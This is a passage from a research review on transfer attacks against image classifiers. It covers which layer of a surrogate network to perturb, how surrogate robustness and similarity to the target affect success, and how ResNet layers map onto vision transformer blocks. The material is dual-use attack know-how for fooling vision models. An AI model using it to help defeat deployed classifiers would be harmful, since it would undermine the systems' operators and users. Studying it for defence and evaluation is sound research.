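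The group's follow-up, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), raises another problem. It added the ordinary loss on the class scores to the single-layer FDA objective. Targeted success rose from 19.4% to 40.3% for transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and from 35.3% to 65.3% for transfer from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201. If the class scores contained mostly model-specific information, adding this loss should have helped little or done harm.

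They added the class-score loss because the correlation at the best layer was low, which meant that FDA did not reliably reach the chosen class even on the surrogate. An attack on the class scores alone rarely reached the chosen class in the target. The scores evidently contain useful information about how to change the image, but the changes found from them alone usually work only on the surrogate. Adding the class-score loss lowered untargeted success, from 90.3% to 84.4% for the first pair, so the scores help an attack reach a chosen class but do not help it cause misclassification in general.

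Training can also change how well late features transfer. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) used surrogates trained to be slightly robust to adversarial images. Attacks on their representation layer, just before the class scores, transferred well even from convolutional networks to transformers. Late features in ordinary surrogates are apparently model-specific partly because of how those surrogates are trained.

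### Swapping in parts of the target

The experiments above compare layers that differ in many ways. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, changed one part of the attack at a time. They split a network with α layers into a lower part h, made of the first β layers, and an upper part. For a ReLU network, the gradient that reaches the pixels is then a product:

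$$\nabla_x L = \underbrace{\nabla_x h}_{\text{lower part}}\;\underbrace{W_{\beta+1}\prod_{i=\beta+1}^{\alpha-1} D_i W_{i+1}}_{\text{upper part}}\;\underbrace{(p-y)}_{\text{class scores}}$$

The W are weights. Each D is a mask with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every neuron the ReLU has switched off. The last factor is the predicted probabilities p minus the correct answer y, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest.

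Li and colleagues ran I-FGSM on the surrogate in ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, replacing either the masks or the last factor with the target's. Both replacements improved transfer considerably, with the last factor helping more in the early steps and the masks slightly more at the end. They suggest a vicious circle in which the surrogate becomes confident in a wrong answer sooner than the target does, so the two gradients diverge further with every step.

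An attacker couldn't make this swap in practice because it requires access to the target, but as an intervention it is better evidence than a correlation. Differences in the upper layers reduce transfer, and an objective at a hidden layer avoids them by leaving those layers out. The experiment doesn't show the depth at which transfer should peak, because Li and colleagues did not repeat the swap at every depth. They also assumed, following earlier work, that the lower parts of different networks are similar.

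### ILA's guide direction

Huang and colleagues explain the peak with three factors. Two of them improve transfer with depth and one reduces it.

The first concerns the guide, the adversarial image x′ whose effect at layer l ILA tries to enlarge. They define the best transfer direction as the direction of the perturbation that fools the most networks in a large set M:

$$\arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \;\sum_{m\in M} \mathbb{1}\big[m(x') \neq m(x)\big]$$

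They estimated the best direction at each layer of the surrogate using an image designed to fool all four of their CIFAR-10 networks. They then measured the angle between the change this image caused in the layer's output and the change an ordinary I-FGSM image caused. The angle shrank with depth, so an I-FGSM guide points closer to the best direction at later layers.

Some of that shrinkage is probably trivial. A CIFAR-10 network outputs only ten class scores, so two attacks that both lower the score of the correct class will look similar at the output even if their effects on earlier layers differ.

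To test whether the guide matters, Huang and colleagues gave ILA the image that fools several networks as its guide. As they had expected, transfer improved a lot at the early layers and little at the late ones. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the networks used to make the guide included the targets. The pattern across layers is more convincing, since the guide had this advantage at every layer.

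*Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* provides cleaner evidence that the guide matters. On CIFAR-100, ordinary I-FGSM images transferred better the more steps the attack ran, but the best guides for ILA were images from about the tenth step. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* attributes this to later images overfitting the surrogate. Li and colleagues found that drifting away from the guide also weakens the attack. For VGG-19 networks with identical lower layers, ILA's final change had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the guide, and it raised the target's loss less than a smaller change exactly along the guide did.

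### Linearity as a help and a hindrance

The other two factors concern the path from the attacked layer to the output. ILA pushes the activations in a straight line, in effect treating the decision boundary as a flat surface perpendicular to the guide. This approximation improves with depth because fewer nonlinear steps remain, and at the last layer the surrogate's boundary is flat.

Transfer depends on the boundary that many networks share, which Huang and colleagues define by the majority vote of a large set of networks. They expect this shared boundary to be straighter than the surrogate's in most layers, because combining networks smooths out individual irregularities. At the last layer, the surrogate's boundary is exactly linear, so the shared boundary can't be straighter and is probably more curved. They think this reversal causes the fall in transfer.

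The results on the surrogate are consistent with this, because the guide's mismatch with other networks and the shape of their boundaries do not matter there. With ResNet-18 as surrogate and an I-FGSM guide, ILA reduced the accuracy of the other three networks most when it attacked the end of the third stage. That attack reduced ResNet-18's own accuracy to 7.6%, but attacking the best later layer reduced it to 1.8%.

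Huang and colleagues also trained two variants of ResNet-18 with three extra linear layers before the final one, one with nonlinear activations after the extra layers and one without. Transfer fell less steeply towards the output in the variant with activations, as their explanation implies. However, its earlier layers transferred worse, which they attributed to the added nonlinearity. They did not measure the curvature of the boundaries, so the explanation rests on two variants of one architecture.

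A table in their appendix is hard to reconcile with the idea that excessive linearity causes the fall. When the guide came from FGSM, the single-step version of the attack, the best layer of ResNet-18 for attacking SENet-18 was the class-score layer. For the other two targets, that layer was within 1.3 percentage points of the best. The surrogate's boundary is equally linear whichever attack supplies the guide, so linearity should have caused a similar fall with FGSM and I-FGSM. It seems more likely that the I-FGSM guide overfits to the surrogate and that the last layers preserve that overfitting. I would not put too much weight on the result, because the FGSM-guided attacks were weaker overall and the best layers for DenseNet-121 barely moved.

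### More linear surrogates transfer better

Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested linearity more directly. They removed every ReLU from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked a wide ResNet with a budget of 0.03, about 8/255. I-FGSM's success rate rose from 64.3% to 76.7%, even though the surrogate was less accurate without the ReLUs. Further training to recover the accuracy raised the success rate to 91.4%.

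They then left the surrogate intact and ignored the ReLUs only when computing the gradient. This method, LinBP, reached 91.6% without any retraining. With ResNet-50 as surrogate on ImageNet and the same budget, the averages over five targets were:

| Attack | Average transfer success |
|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.2% |
| ILA with an I-FGSM guide | 41.0% |
| LinBP | 46.2% |
| ILA with a LinBP guide | 54.2% |

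A linear top does not seem to make a network a bad surrogate, since LinBP should otherwise have made transfer worse. Excess linearity might still be a problem for ILA, because ILA stops at the attacked layer and relies on the straight-line approximation. Guo and colleagues also warn that removing more and more ReLUs eventually hurts transfer, since an inaccurate surrogate has gradients unlike those of its targets.

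Guo and colleagues suggest that feature-level attacks may work partly because they are more linear, since their objective omits the layers above l and the final loss, but leave this for future work. Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, report that ReLU and max-pooling layers discard part of the gradient on its way back to the pixels, and that discarding less of it improved transfer. On either explanation, an earlier layer should be better, because there are fewer nonlinear steps between it and the image. That could help explain why transfer falls with depth without invoking shared features, but it doesn't explain why transfer rises first.

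### Agreement and influence

The simplest explanation for both the rise and the fall is that a transferable disturbance has to appear in the target as well as the surrogate and also affect the predicted class. The first requirement is harder to meet at late layers, because agreement between the models declines with depth, and the second is harder to meet at early layers. Transfer should peak where going one layer deeper no longer adds enough influence on the prediction to make up for the loss of agreement.

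An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Let d be relative depth, and suppose that influence on the class equals d and that the shared fraction of the features is 1 − d³. If transfer is proportional to their product, then

$$T(d) = d\,(1-d^3) = d - d^4, \qquad T'(d) = 1 - 4d^3 = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = 4^{-1/3} \approx 0.63$$

Neither curve has a peak in the middle, yet their product does. Its position depends on when agreement starts to fall and how far it falls:

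| Shared fraction | Behaviour of agreement | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − d | falls steadily from the start | 0.50 |
| 1 − d³ | falls mostly in the second half | 0.63 |
| 1 − d¹⁰ | stays high until near the end | 0.79 |
| 1 − d³/2 | falls only to one half | 0.79 |
| 1 − d³/5 | falls only to four fifths | 1 (the output) |

The last row is the most important. If agreement falls only a little, the product keeps rising and the output is the best place to attack. Any argument of this kind therefore needs to show that agreement falls steeply enough to produce a peak. The illustration can't show this because all its curves are made up, and a product is only one of many ways the two quantities might combine.

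Whether the decline is steep enough depends on the measure. Individual neurons match much less well than whole layers do, but a feature-level attack doesn't need neurons to match. Suppose the target's activations are a rotated copy of the surrogate's, so that they equal QF_l(x), where Q is a rotation. Then

$$\lVert QF_l(x') - QF_l(x)\rVert_2 = \lVert F_l(x') - F_l(x)\rVert_2, \qquad (Q\Delta''_l)\cdot(Q\Delta'_l) = \Delta''_l\cdot\Delta'_l$$

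Rotating a layer's feature space changes neither the distance objective of Naseer and colleagues nor ILA's dot product, so if two networks' features differ only by a rotation, the same image is optimal for both. The relevant measure of agreement is therefore the Procrustes score, which allows for rotations.

Changes added directly to a network's activations transfer poorly. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove that after a random rotation of a layer with H dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network is roughly √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first. For 512 dimensions that is about 3.5%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. They also trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Pixel perturbations transferred between these networks, but perturbations to a hidden layer hardly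 did, except occasionally at the earliest layer they tried. Feature-level attacks change the pixels and use the hidden layer only to decide how, so this result isn't evidence against them.

### Evidence for the influence half

The attack that Li and colleagues developed provides an indirect test of whether early layers fail for lack of influence. It runs the perturbed image up to a chosen layer, shrinks the change there by a factor γ, and passes the result through the rest of the surrogate to compute the ordinary classification loss:

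$$\max_{x'} \; L\Big(g\big(h(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}(h(x') - h(x))\big),\, y\Big)$$

The attacker can therefore use the upper layers g to find which changes matter for the class, wherever the split is. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, the average success rate over 13 targets was above 53% for every split from the initial layers, before the residual blocks, to the tenth of the 16 blocks. The main results use the split at the end of the second stage, which reached 57.1%. The advantage over other methods was especially large at early layers.

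This result is expected if early layers are poor places to attack mainly because an objective that stops there includes no information about the class. It isn't a clean test, since shrinking the change also made the surrogate's gradients match the target's more closely. In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues likewise say that mixing adversarial features with clean features from other images reduces overfitting to the surrogate.

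### Two doubts about agreement

The explanation for the fall in transfer also has problems. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that similarity between networks is highest in the first layers but rises again somewhat in the last ones. By this explanation, transfer should also recover near the output, but it usually doesn't. The rise in similarity was smaller in a second analysis of the same data, and it may only reflect that all the networks end by separating the same classes.

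The other doubt comes from model stitching. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* reports that the lower layers of one CIFAR-10 network can be stitched at any depth to the upper layers of another trained from different random starting weights, with error rising by at most about 3 percentage points. For ordinary images, then, the upper layers of one network can use even the late features of another after a simple linear adjustment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that late features are specific to one model.

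However, the stitching layer learns from clean images and can ignore any activation directions that the upper layers don't need. An adversarial image may change the activations in exactly those directions, so two networks could agree well on clean images and still respond differently to an attack.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The explanations overlap, but each makes at least one prediction that the others don't:

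| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence from interventions | Evidence from correlation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features turn model-specific | The peak stays at the same layer for every attack on a surrogate | Adding the class scores helps, which counts against it | Detector correlation, separability and disruption |
| ILA's three factors | A better guide helps early layers most, and a curved path to the output delays the fall | Guide made from several networks, ResNet-18 variants; LinBP counts against the third factor | Shrinking angle with depth |
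| Agreement and influence | The peak moves earlier for a target that agrees less with the surrogate | Good early-layer results when the objective includes the upper layers | Decline of similarity with depth |

Transfer peaks at nearly the same depth across convolutional targets, which counts against the prediction in the last row but doesn't rule it out. A proper test would have to vary agreement deliberately.

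*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment in which correlations between features in the training data affected how similarly two models arranged those features. Transfer between the models was 98% when all the features were correlated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 5% when they were uncorrelated. Shared geometry therefore seems to matter a great deal for transfer, but the experiment did not vary the attacked layer, so it does not show how depth affects transfer.

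One could test the role of depth by building a series of targets from a single surrogate. Each target would keep the surrogate's first k blocks frozen and train the remaining blocks from new random weights. Li and colleagues already used a pair of VGG-19 networks with identical lower layers, but only at one depth. The same layer sweep would then be repeated against every target. The peak should move deeper as k grows if shared features determine its position, and stay roughly where it is if the shape of the surrogate's decision boundary does.

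Yosinski and colleagues found that freezing the lower layers can reduce the target's accuracy by breaking co-adaptation between layers, so the comparison should include only targets of similar accuracy. Also, both a changeover to model-specific features and a balance between agreement and influence could produce a peak that follows k. To tell them apart, one would hold k fixed and change the objective, for example from untargeted to targeted. If the cause is a balance, the peak should move, because early layers can cause errors more easily than they can produce a chosen class.

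## Whether similar networks share adversarial examples

If shared features make attacks transfer, attacks should transfer better between networks with more similar features. Researchers can test this by scoring the similarity of many pairs of networks and checking whether transfer success rises with the score. This test doesn't require choosing a layer.

Whether similar networks share adversarial examples depends on the measure of similarity. CKA, which compares activations on clean images, has predicted transfer poorly. Gradient similarity has predicted it much better, and this similarity depends heavily on how the two networks were trained.

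### CKA across twenty networks

In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel compared 20 convolutional networks, from AlexNet to DenseNet-201. They scored the similarity of each pair by averaging CKA over the layers, and measured transfer between the networks in 14 attack settings. Using four kinds of correlation coefficient, they found no attack whose success consistently followed similarity across the networks. There were hints of a trend for AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets, but none for the ResNets. The most similar pair, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, had one of the lowest transfer rates for attacks that need only a network's outputs.

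Averaging over all layers includes many comparisons between early layers of one network and late layers of another, which could hide a real link between similarity and transfer. Klause and Bunzel therefore also computed a score using only layers at similar relative depths. This score separated the network families better but did not improve the prediction of transfer.

This is a weak test because the CKA scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around a mean of 0.45. The success rates are also odd, since targeted versions of one standard attack transferred 93% of the time on average, compared with about 2% for the targeted momentum attack of Inkawhich and colleagues. The study probably counts success differently from the other experiments, which makes its null result hard to interpret.

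Klause and Bunzel had more success with a decision tree that predicted transfer from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. For targeted attacks that need only a network's outputs, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true rate. However, those rates varied little, averaging 94% with a standard deviation of 3 points. On all targeted attacks together, the tree did slightly worse than always guessing the average.

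Even the good result may have little to do with similarity. The number of layers nearly identifies a network, and Klause and Bunzel split the pairs at random, so the tree's training data usually included attacks on each test target from other surrogates. The tree could have learned which targets are easy to fool. A tree trained on the layer counts alone would show whether CKA added anything, but Klause and Bunzel do not report one.

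### A proposal to choose surrogates by CKA

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose using CKA to test a network before its release. A company can't try every surrogate that an attacker might use, so it would pick a few that are very similar to its own network and a few that are very different. The hope is that these cover different sets of adversarial images. For a network M and candidate surrogates S, the two groups are

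$$\{S : \mathrm{CKA}(S, M) \ge r_1\} \quad \text{and} \quad \{S : \mathrm{CKA}(S, M) \le r_2\}$$

with suggested thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35. The company would use at least one surrogate from each group and preferably five or more in total, then estimate its risk by regression.

Cox and Bunzel propose a procedure but report no measurements. They take the thresholds from the range of scores in the 20-network study, which they also cite as evidence that CKA can estimate the success of attacks that need only a network's outputs. That study supports this claim only for the decision tree described above.

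The thresholds are also impractical. They lie two standard deviations from the mean, so if the scores follow a bell curve, only about four of the 190 pairs would reach the upper threshold, and most of the 20 networks would have no similar surrogate. Testing with a varied set of surrogates is still sensible, but nobody has shown that choosing them by CKA works better than choosing them by architecture or at random.

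### Similar gradients

An attack follows the surrogate's gradient, so the gradients of the two networks are a more natural thing to compare. Let g_s and g_t be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss with respect to the pixels. For simplicity, suppose that the budget ε limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. A single step along the surrogate's gradient then changes the target's loss by approximately

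$$g_t \cdot \frac{\epsilon\, g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert_2} = \epsilon \,\lVert g_t \rVert_2 \cos(g_s, g_t)$$

The cosine measures how well the two networks agree on which changes to the image do harm. The length of g_t measures how sensitive the target is and doesn't depend on the surrogate, so some targets are easier to fool whichever surrogate the attacker uses. In the 20-network study, transferred attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against the largest RegNet and 68% against SqueezeNet. A measure of similarity between two networks can't account for the part of this gap that comes from the target's sensitivity.

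Gradient similarity correlates with transfer in some controlled comparisons. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports the correlation between gradient similarity and the target's accuracy after the attack for 15 pairs of CIFAR-10 networks. The correlations ranged from −0.57 to −0.99, so attacks were more successful when gradients were better aligned. But each correlation covers a single pair over the epochs of the surrogate's training. The results help an attacker decide when to stop training a surrogate, but are less useful for predicting which of several targets the attack will fool.

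The formula assumes that the gradient stays the same along the whole step, which becomes less true as the budget grows. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) therefore also considers the surrogate's smoothness, or how little its gradient changes around the image. For a fixed target, smoothness and gradient similarity both correlated strongly with attack success, much more so than the surrogate's accuracy did. The best balance between smoothness and similarity depended on the budget.

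Architectural similarity is a useful but incomplete guide to whether adversarial examples transfer between two models. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) reports that it is a reliable indicator of transfer, but that an attacker did better by choosing a surrogate separately for each image, based on how well the adversarial image fooled other models the attacker already had. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), two surrogates with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights differed noticeably in how well their adversarial examples transferred.

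### Copying one image's features onto another

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested more directly whether networks share features in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They perturbed a photograph until its activations in the surrogate's last hidden layer, which they call the representation layer, resembled those of an unrelated guide image. They then checked whether the two images also had similar representations in other networks, as expected if the networks share features.

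The surrogates were ResNet-50s that differed in their adversarial training radius, which is the maximum length of the perturbations that an attack adds to the training images. Springer and colleagues used ten radii from 0 (ordinary training) to 5. A perturbation that changes every pixel value of a 224×224 image by the full attack budget of 16/255 has a length of about 24, so a radius of 0.1 is tiny.

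They paired each of ten guide images with 990 starting images to make 9,900 adversarial images per surrogate, then measured the cosine similarity between each adversarial image and its guide in the target's representation layer. In a separate experiment, they ran an ordinary targeted attack on the class scores for 300 steps. The table shows both results at three training radii.

| Target | Representation similarity at radius 0 / 0.1 / 1 | Targeted success at radius 0 / 0.1 / 1 |
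|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.33 / 0.53 / 0.49 | 40.0% / 78.8% / 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.67 / 0.73 / 0.68 | 77.9% / 84.0% / 67.0% |
| Vision transformer | 0.07 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 3.9% / 33.4% / 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.4% / 11.2% / 26.7% |

CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions, so it differs from the surrogate in both architecture and training objective. Adversarial examples made with the ordinary ResNet-50 almost never caused CLIP to output the chosen class, but those made with slightly robust versions did so fairly often. The gains disappeared with more robustness, and at a radius of 5, similarity in VGG-16 was back at 0.33. Springer and colleagues suggest that attacks on very robust networks don't change many of the fragile features that ordinary networks rely on, because very robust networks don't use them.

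They conclude that the features of ordinary networks may not overlap much, and that attacks from ordinary surrogates succeed through a few especially vulnerable features. Even a small overlap can be enough for a targeted attack, since attacks on DenseNet-121 reached the chosen class 78% of the time with the ordinary surrogate.

The absolute similarities are hard to interpret because the table has no baseline for unperturbed images, so comparisons within a row are safer. Two unrelated photographs may already have a fairly high cosine similarity in some networks, which could explain why CLIP's score is 0.53 even though almost no targeted attack on it succeeds.

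This result is evidence against the idea that ordinary networks share whatever an attack can exploit. But the experiment covers only the last hidden layer, where separately trained networks are least similar by most measures and where attacks usually transfer less well in layer sweeps. The success of hidden-layer attacks from ordinary surrogates suggests that something in earlier layers does carry over. Still, the 2021 result adds to the doubt that similarity on clean images is good evidence of sharing.

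### How robust the surrogate should be

Later studies have produced conflicting results on whether robust surrogates are better. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. For the transfer tests, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and a robust version. They attacked 2,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

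Robust networks are less accurate even on clean images, so the table below also shows clean accuracy, averaged from the paper's full results, and the share of it that the attack removed.

| Surrogate | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
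| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Robust surrogates are better against both standard and robust targets, but the difference is much larger when the target is robust. Against standard targets, the robust surrogate was better in 27 of 32 pairs. Three of the five exceptions were pairs from the same family, such as DenseNet-121 attacking DenseNet-201. An attacker who knows the target's family therefore seems better off with a surrogate from that family than with a robust one. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Awad and colleagues trained the robust networks themselves but downloaded the standard ones, which were trained with different recipes.

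Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, got the opposite result for standard targets. They ran nine attacks against 163 targets. On ImageNet, attacks from standard surrogates lowered the accuracy of standard targets by 33.2 percentage points on average, while attacks from defended surrogates lowered it by only 5.4 to 8.2 points. Against defended targets, defended surrogates did better, lowering accuracy by 3.4 to 4.4 points, compared with 1.7 for standard surrogates. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10. Both studies found that a robust surrogate is better against a robust target.

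Differences in perturbation budgets probably explain most of the disagreement. Awad and colleagues trained their networks to resist changes of 2/255 and attacked with changes of 16/255. Fenaux and colleagues took defended networks from the benchmark RobustBench and attacked with the budgets the benchmark uses for testing, 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Attacks of that size often fail even on the surrogate. They are also probably too small to change the coarse features a robust network relies on, and the fragile features they could easily change barely affect its gradient.

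One of the nine attacks, LGV, provides some support for this. It continues training the surrogate with a high learning rate before attacking, which Fenaux and colleagues suspect removes some of the surrogate's robustness. On CIFAR-10, LGV raised the error of standard targets to 91.9% using the median defended surrogate, while the other eight attacks reached at most 29.8% with the same surrogate. If their suspicion is right, this result fits the 2021 finding that a little robustness is best.

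Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether more robust surrogates transfer better among defended networks. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of the ten to attack the other defended networks. The surrogate's robustness and transfer had a correlation between −0.5 and 0.5 for every attack, and they concluded that robustness is not a significant factor.

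This doesn't contradict the 2021 result, because all ten surrogates were defended, so the comparison leaves out ordinary networks and probably slightly robust ones too. A linear correlation would also miss an effect that rises and then falls. With only ten networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. The surrogates also differed in architecture and training method, which adds noise. The finding is best read as applying only to strongly defended networks, among which more robustness doesn't reliably help.

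### Same architecture, different training

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked a standard ResNet-50 with adversarial images made on a robust one, and vice versa. They used only images that all the networks classified correctly, a perturbation budget of 4/255, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially I-FGSM from a random starting point. Images made on the standard network fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and images made on the robust network fooled the standard one 5.6% of the time. Six attacks designed for transfer did little better, reaching at most 2.2% and 6.4% respectively. They conclude that architecture alone does not explain transfer.

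That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it appears to, because almost no adversarial examples transfer at this perturbation budget. PGD images from the standard ResNet-50 fooled three standard networks of other architectures only 2.8% of the time on average, less often than images from the robust ResNet-50 fooled the standard one. The experiment also lacks the obvious control, a second standard ResNet-50 trained from different random weights. If transfer between two standard ResNet-50s were also around 5%, there would be no drop in transfer to attribute to the difference in training.

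With a budget of 16/255, training mattered far more. PGD from the standard ResNet-50 averaged 6.2% against the other standard networks, while PGD from a robust Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, averaged 78.5% against all four. The two source networks also differ in architecture, so not all of the gap comes from robustness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that success at this budget may reflect general damage to the image, which would make it poor evidence of shared weaknesses. But the standard ResNet-50 achieved very little with the same budget, so the size of the change can't explain the result by itself, and PGD on the robust network must have found more damaging directions.

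They also measured which pixels each network is sensitive to. They marked every pixel value as +1, −1 or 0 according to whether the gradient there was positive, negative or negligible, then computed the cosine similarity between the maps of two networks. Similarity was near zero between two standard networks and between a standard and a robust one, but consistently positive between robust networks. The success rates of transfer attacks followed the same pattern after each was divided by the success rate of a direct attack on the target.

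*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) uses a variant of CKA that is sensitive to small changes in the image, and reports that different architectures become more similar as adversarial training gets stronger. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compares which changes to an image two networks ignore. On CIFAR-10, ResNets trained with the same loss agreed closely in their last hidden layer, but agreed less when only one was trained adversarially. Ordinary CKA was high for all the similarly trained pairs and did not capture how much their invariances differed.

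### Which target and which layer

Nearly all the evidence so far is about predicting which targets an attack will transfer to, which is a different problem from predicting which layer to attack. An attacker who knows something about the target can improve their chances by using a source network trained in a similar way. Matching the architecture probably helps too, if both networks are standard. No one has shown that CKA adds much beyond this.

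Even a perfect predictor of the target would not settle the layer. Let T(l, t) be the success rate when the attacker disturbs layer l of a fixed surrogate and sends the image to target t. If the sweeps of Inkawhich and colleagues are right that the curve over depth keeps its shape from one target to the next, then roughly

$$T(l, t) \approx a(t)\, b(l)$$

Even if similarity between the networks completely determined a(t), an attacker could still learn nothing from it about b(l), which determines the best layer. For instance, the gap between DenseNet-201 and MobileNetV2 under their second attack is a difference in a(t), so it gives no reason to attack a different layer.

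Comparing similarity layer by layer doesn't solve this either, because the scores are highest at the first layers. Adversarial training also seems to increase sharing throughout the network, not only in the middle layers. In the shared-invariance study, networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 agreed more at every layer after adversarial training.

Repeating the 2021 representation experiment at every depth could address the layer question. One would match the guide image's activations at each block of an ordinary and a slightly robust ResNet-50, then measure the match at every block of the target. If ordinary networks share mid-level features that attacks can use, the two surrogates should do about equally well up to the middle blocks and differ only after them. If the ordinary surrogate is already far behind in the early blocks, the usual explanation for attacking the middle would be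 doubtful, even if the middle were still the best place to attack.

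## Layer choice in vision transformers

A plain vision transformer lacks the drops in resolution that can guide an attacker's choice of layer in a convolutional network. In a layer sweep on two transformers trained without labels, the best layer was close to the output, not in the middle, though the sweep gives only a rough idea of how sharp the peak is. Which activations the attacker disturbs inside a block seems to matter more than which block they choose.

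### One width and one running sum

ViT-Base turns a 224×224 image into 196 patch tokens and adds a class token, which it uses for classification. Every block therefore outputs 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 151,296 activations. In ResNet-50, the number of activations falls eightfold between the end of the first stage and the end of the last.

The blocks also share one running sum. Block i adds an attention correction aᵢ and a correction mᵢ from the MLP, the small network that processes each token separately. Leaving out normalisation, the output of block k is

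$$z_k = z_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a_i + m_i)$$

where z₀ holds the embedded patches. A ResNet re-projects its running sum whenever the resolution changes. ViT-Base never does, so z₀ is still a term in the output of the last block. The output of block 6 is a sum of 13 terms, and block 7 keeps all of them and adds two. An attack on block 6 will therefore also disturb block 7 unless the new corrections happen to cancel the change.

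In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) divided the norm of the activations on each skip path by the norm of the correction added to them. This ratio was much higher in ViT-B/16 than in ResNet-50 throughout. In the first half of the transformer, the class token passed through almost unchanged while the patch tokens received large corrections, and in the second half the pattern reversed. The class token in an early block therefore probably holds little information about the image for an attack to change.

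They then trained transformers without the skip connections in one block. The layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, and accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle. This is good evidence that skip connections make a transformer's layers so similar.

Transformers also differ from convolutional networks in using attention. Each block has several attention heads, and each head separately sets how much every token draws on the others. In the lowest blocks, some heads attended only to nearby patches and others to the whole image, while in the highest blocks all of them attended to the whole image. Raghu and colleagues took groups of heads from the first block, from the most local to the most global, and compared their output with early ResNet layers. Similarity fell steadily as the heads became more global. Separately trained convolutional networks have the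 most similar features in their early layers, but a transformer's first block already contains features that early ResNet layers lack.

### Where a ResNet layer falls in a transformer

Raghu and colleagues computed CKA between every pair of layers within each network, mostly using networks trained on JFT-300M, a much larger dataset than ImageNet. The ResNets showed distinct stages, with low similarity between early and late layers. The transformers' layers were nearly uniform, and even the lowest and highest were fairly similar. The team approximated the unbiased version of CKA on batches of 1,024 images, so a shortage of images is unlikely to explain the contrast.

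Comparing the two families gave a lopsided match. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. The final third of the transformer's layers was less similar to every ResNet layer, probably because those layers mainly work on the class token. If positions within each part match proportionally, a ResNet layer at relative depth r corresponds to a transformer layer at

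$$d(r) = \begin{cases} r/2 & \text{if } r \le 1/2 \\ 1/4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,(r - 1/2) & \text{if } r > 1/2 \end{cases}$$

| Position in ResNet-50 | Relative depth | Matching depth in a transformer | Block of ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway (block 8) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Best layer in three of four sweeps (block 12) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 5 |
| Best layer in the fourth sweep (block 15) | 0.94 | 0.54 | 6 or 7 |
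| Last block | 1 | 0.58 | 7 |

The middle of ResNet-50 corresponds to the third block of ViT-Base, and the middle of ViT-Base corresponds to one of the last blocks of ResNet-50. An attacker who keeps the same relative depth when switching between the two families therefore targets a quite different part of the computation.

The table is only a rough guide. Raghu and colleagues counted normalisation layers and activations inside the blocks as separate layers, so their fractions don't translate exactly into blocks. The match also varies between models. About the lowest 60 layers of ResNet-50 resembled about the lowest 25 of ViT-B/32, while the lowest 100 layers of ResNet-152 resembled the lowest 30 of the much larger ViT-H/14.

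Still, the match makes the 2018 hypothesis testable on transformers. If the best layer is the last one whose features the target shares, an attack from a transformer on a convolutional network should work best at a relative depth of about 0.6 and get worse at deeper layers. The best layer should be deeper when the target is also a transformer.

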